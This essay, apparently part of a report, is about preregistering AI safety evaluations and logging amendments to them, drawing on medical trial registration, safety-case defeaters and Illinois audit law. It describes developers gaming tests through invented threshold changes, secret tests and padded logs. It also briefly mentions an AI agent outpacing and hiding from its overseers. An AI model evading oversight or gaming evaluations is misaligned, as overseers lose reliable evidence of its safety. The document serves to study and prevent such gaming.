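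*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) includes a rescoring of this kind for programs that extract relationships from documents. The researchers scored predictions with both the original and a revised answer key to avoid mistaking a change in the key for a change in the programs. They froze their plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026 and recorded the time of every later change.

### The invented developer's log

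The log covers five separate replies to the 30 failures the evaluator reported on 2 April. The last reply belongs to the variant in which the claim covers every language. The dates and numbers are invented.

| Amendment and reason | What it newly rules out | New prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April: drop 12 failed prompts, because account owners sent them | Many such prompts among the passes | Reviewers will find almost none in a sample of passes | Nobody has reviewed the passes | Undecided |
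| 20 April: retrain on the 30 failed prompts, to repair the chatbot | 20 or more failures by version 4.3 | Version 4.3 will fail on fewer than 20 of 1,000 fresh prompts | 24 failures | Claim about version 4.3 refuted |
| 4 May: permit general explanations of password theft, because security courses give them | Nothing | None | 8 failures remain, but 178 refusals become needless | Ad hoc as a defence of the old claim |
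| 11 May: raise the limit to 3%, because it is "the industry norm" | Nothing | None | The same 30 failures now pass | Ad hoc |
| 1 June: diagnose a language fault, because most failures were not in English | A rate near 1% in twenty untested languages | A rate of about 12% in those languages | About 12%, then 6 failures in 1,000 after retraining | Progressive |

The selective audit is inconclusive because the developer has checked only the failures. A blind review of 100 randomly chosen passes, with a few planted faults to test the reviewers, would settle the matter. The lower failure rate stands if the reviewers find almost no faulty prompts besides the planted ones, and no harmful answers that the grader missed. If faults are as common among the passes as among the failures, the rate returns to its original level. The developer can't count the audit in its favour until someone completes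 this review, and it withdraws the claim if that doesn't happen within 14 days.

A rule or limit may still prove justified after an unfavourable verdict. The new refusal rule may be better than the old one, and bank records might later justify a limit of 3%. In either case, the developer should add a new entry with the new reason and its prediction, and leave the old entry unchanged.

The language diagnosis gets the best verdict even though the original claim is still false for the languages in question. Since every entry cites the same 30 failures, readers can also see how many replies the developer tried. If the developer published only the last one, it would look much more perceptive than it was.

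### What happened in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have kept public records of this kind for years. Before a trial starts, they register its outcomes, the measurements they will use to judge the treatment. If they register deaths within a year but instead report hospital visits within a month, they have switched outcomes, and the switch may hide a disappointing result.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked how often this happens. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, and compared each report with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare any switch, so the team counted openly declared switches as correct. It found that:

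- authors correctly reported 76% of the 97 registered primary outcomes, and 55% of the 818 secondary ones
- authors added 365 new outcomes without saying so, or more than five per trial
- 58 of the trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction letter.

The team sent all 58 letters to the journals, which published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of the 20 it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

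These results show that registration alone doesn't stop people from switching outcomes. The study had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration reduces the problem. But nobody could have found the switches without the registered outcomes, and checking each trial against them took between one and seven hours. Enforcement was weak because journals that had endorsed the rule often refused to print evidence that authors had broken it. Goldacre and colleagues followed the rule themselves by declaring two outcomes they had added at the end of their own study. They also acknowledged two coding errors among the 756 discrepancies they had recorded.

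Some psychology journals go further and offer registered reports, for which reviewers assess the study plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

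Chance can't explain a difference that large. But nobody assigned the researchers to a format at random, and some may have chosen registered reports for ideas they already doubted. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that the format reduces selective publication, false positives or both. The 96% is suspicious in any case, because to reach it honestly, psychologists would need to be right about nearly every effect they test for and run studies large enough to detect those effects nearly every time.

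### What does not transfer to AI

A medical trial takes months or years, so researchers can seldom run it privately before they register it. The invented developer could run its 1,000 prompts in an afternoon, look at the result and register the test the next morning. The date on the plan would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the plan came before the result. The developer therefore has to register the test before the model exists, or let somebody else write the prompts.

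A drug stays the same during a trial, but a developer may replace a chatbot halfway through a test, so the plan has to cover what happens then.

Scheel and colleagues' comparison would be misleading for safety tests. A developer that finds and repairs faults before a registered test should usually pass, so a 96% pass rate would not be suspicious in itself. Counting undeclared changes, as COMPare did, would be more useful. Registered reports also depend on a journal's promise to publish whatever the result. AI developers usually decide which results the public sees, but an outside evaluator could insist on a similar promise before starting work.

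Changes to grading rules are easier to audit in AI than in medicine in one respect, because evaluators who save a chatbot's answers can grade them again under any later rule. Doctors can't go back and measure something in patients that nobody recorded at the time.

### AI evaluations with registered plans

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls advance registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. His own study is an exception, as he registered four specific predictions about how scaffolding would affect particular benchmarks. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffolding, and analysed 60,112 answers. He reports that only one of the four predictions held up.

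Gringras also published a numbered log of nine departures from the plan. He later reversed four of them, so the final analysis followed the plan on those points. The others include the addition of a sixth model, a change of statistical method and a configuration error that halved the permitted length of some answers.

A change to one of the benchmarks would have looked suspicious without the record. Gringras had registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After he began collecting answers, he realised that the questions tested factual knowledge about AI instead. He registered a replacement set in an addendum and kept the first set as a control, so readers can see the results of both.

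The study also shows why the grading rules belong in the plan. Gringras used a language model to judge refusals, as he had registered. A program that looks for typical refusal words would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

A log can also reveal that nobody ran a planned check. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) measured the harm that chatbots do by withholding medical information from people who need it, on a scale from 0 to 4. The main grader was a language model, and the plan was to revise its instructions if it didn't agree well enough with physicians. Two physicians scored 100 answers, but the main grader had scored only seven of them, and the check never took place. On those seven, the grader's average was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are very few, but they suggest the grader was too severe.

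Gringras's main result is that models withhold more from patients than from doctors who ask about the same case. The average difference was 0.38 points with the main grader and 0.22 with a second grader, which agreed with one physician about as well as the two physicians agreed with each other. Readers know to treat the larger figure with caution because Gringras published a table that compares each registered test with what he actually did.

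Other papers report similar departures from their registered plans. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reports that its program left out a registered correction for testing several hypotheses at once. *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification* (2026) describes a test of whether certain phrases make a system leak personal data. The researchers never ran the main measurement they had registered, so they wrote "none" under confirmatory results.

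The value of a registered date depends on who keeps it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) registered ten hypotheses internally and concedes that outsiders can't audit the timestamps. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its whole test specification before any data was collected, using software that records every change to a file, and argues that the file's history would show any tampering. But whoever controls the only copy of the history can rewrite it, so someone else should hold a copy. An easier option is to publish a hash of the plan, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single letter of the plan.

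*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a good answer to the problem of running a test before registering it. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, registered the final version on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. They couldn't have looked at those results in advance, because the models weren't yet available to them. A developer testing its own model can't rely on other companies' release dates in this way, but it can register the test before training begins.

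Some of this work can be automated. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an AI agent that audits other models. The agent must commit to a statistical test, a baseline and the direction of the expected effect before it sends any queries about a hypothesis, and must reuse that plan in every later round. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, covers whether the public can verify that the developers of a test registered its design before they built it.

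Sealed test items, such as the official AILuminate prompts, protect against developers training on the test. A sealed set still needs a pass mark registered before testing, or the developer can decide what counts as a pass after seeing the score.

### When a safety case meets a defeater

A safety case can have its own log. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses "defeater" for any information that challenges part of the argument. For example, a successful emergency drill may seem to show that a company could shut down a dangerous system in time. Evidence that the company ignores its own emergency protocol would defeat that claim.

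People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that others also try to make it fail. The team that wrote the case first searches for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might not hold. Colleagues who didn't work on the case search next, and then outsiders do. After each round, the team changes the argument or the system to address the findings. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered that it might launch by accident.

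The rules for handling a defeater are strict:

- If investigators confirm a doubt about a claim, the claim becomes "unsupported".
- If they confirm a defeater that directly contradicts the claim, the claim becomes "false".
- If they can neither confirm nor refute the defeater, the claim stays unsupported.
- When a claim is unsupported, so is every claim that rests on it, including the one at the top.

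Suppose the invented 1% claim rests partly on the assumption that the grader is accurate, and an engineer notices that nobody has tested the grader on answers in verse. Both the assumption and the claim are now unsupported. If people regrade a sample of verse by hand and agree with the grader, the developer can restore both. If they find that the grader misses half of the harmful verse, the developer has to fix the grader, narrow the claim or withdraw the claim, and log the decision.

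*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case with a table of defeaters. One of them, marked "Acknowledged, unresolved", is that an AI agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is bad at hiding what it does. The researchers are right that an open defeater isn't evidence that the case will fail, because an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. But by the rules that Barrett and colleagues describe, nobody should treat the top claim as established while such a defeater remains open.

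The method also allows minor doubts to remain if the developer explicitly assesses and accepts the risk. A developer under pressure could rescue its case by reclassifying a serious defeater as a minor doubt. This reclassification is an amendment, so it needs a log entry and an outside verdict.

Resolving one defeater may do little for the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which have to hold. If the doubts about them are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the seven confidences:

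- 95% confidence in each component gives 0.95⁷, or about 70% overall.
- 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% in each component.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should make people more confident than they were before anyone raised it, or only restore their earlier confidence. Mayo's idea of severity suggests that the answer depends on how the developer refuted the defeater. Confidence should rise if the challenge led to a test that the system passed but would probably have failed had the challenger been right, and should only return to its earlier level if the challenger had misread a diagram.

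### Who can check

The developer shouldn't be the only one to audit its own log. External evaluators have no product to sell, but they usually see only what the company shows them, and their reports may need the company's approval, as METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol did. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a period and can search internal records for tests that the company ran but never reported. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data came close to this. However, an embedded evaluator needs the company's permission, and confidentiality can prevent it from publishing the reasons for its conclusions.

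Access depends less on goodwill when the law requires it. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date for the audit requirement as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

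Lawyers' summaries describe several safeguards:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).
- The law requires screening for conflicts of interest and publication of a report, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.
- The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini.

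The audit is narrow, though, because the law, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), requires "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on developers' safety frameworks. An auditor could correctly report that a developer had followed its framework even if the developer had raised a threshold in March in order to meet it in June. With an amendment log, the auditor could also report whether the developer would have complied under the old threshold. The developer also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even without another conflict of interest. A regulator could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors to companies.

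### Stale tests, secret tests and dishonest logs

Tests become less useful if they never change, because a fixed list of prompts is unlikely to reveal a new kind of attack. Yu and colleagues classified only 2 of the 210 safety benchmarks in their review as looking for entirely unforeseen risks. An evaluator can register the method for writing prompts instead of a permanent list, and write new prompts each time. People should also be free to search for new failures without a plan, as long as they don't present what they find as a measured rate. If someone discovers that the chatbot reveals secrets in verse, a registered test can measure how often it happens. Yu and colleagues suggest letting outsiders submit new failures, which the benchmark's owners would check and add in numbered versions.

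When a test is sealed, the public can't check its prompts for mistakes. Many faults in FrontierMath's mostly unpublished problems survived until 2026. An evaluator can publish each set of prompts after the verdict and write another for the next test. It can also publish a hash of the prompts beforehand to show that nobody replaced them in between. Writing new sets costs money, and prompts about biological weapons may never be safe to publish. The evaluator can show those to several independent specialists who must keep them confidential, but the public then has to trust the specialists.

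A developer can also game a complete log. COMPare counted every declared switch as correct without assessing the reason, so by that standard a developer could declare ten bad amendments and have a perfect record. The developer could also add predictions that are almost sure to come true, such as "the chatbot will refuse at least one request in Portuguese". Whoever gives the verdict should not credit a prediction that would probably have come true even if the amendment were wrong.

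Secret tests are harder to catch. A developer might run twenty tests, register the one it expects to pass and never mention the others. An outside evaluator who holds a test's prompts can count the attempts on that test, but not on tests the developer built itself. An embedded evaluator might find those tests in the company's computing records. Employees may also know about them, and SB 315 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process. A dishonest developer could still escape detection, but when there is a log, it has to keep a false record and rely on its staff to stay silent in order to hide a test, instead of just not mentioning it.
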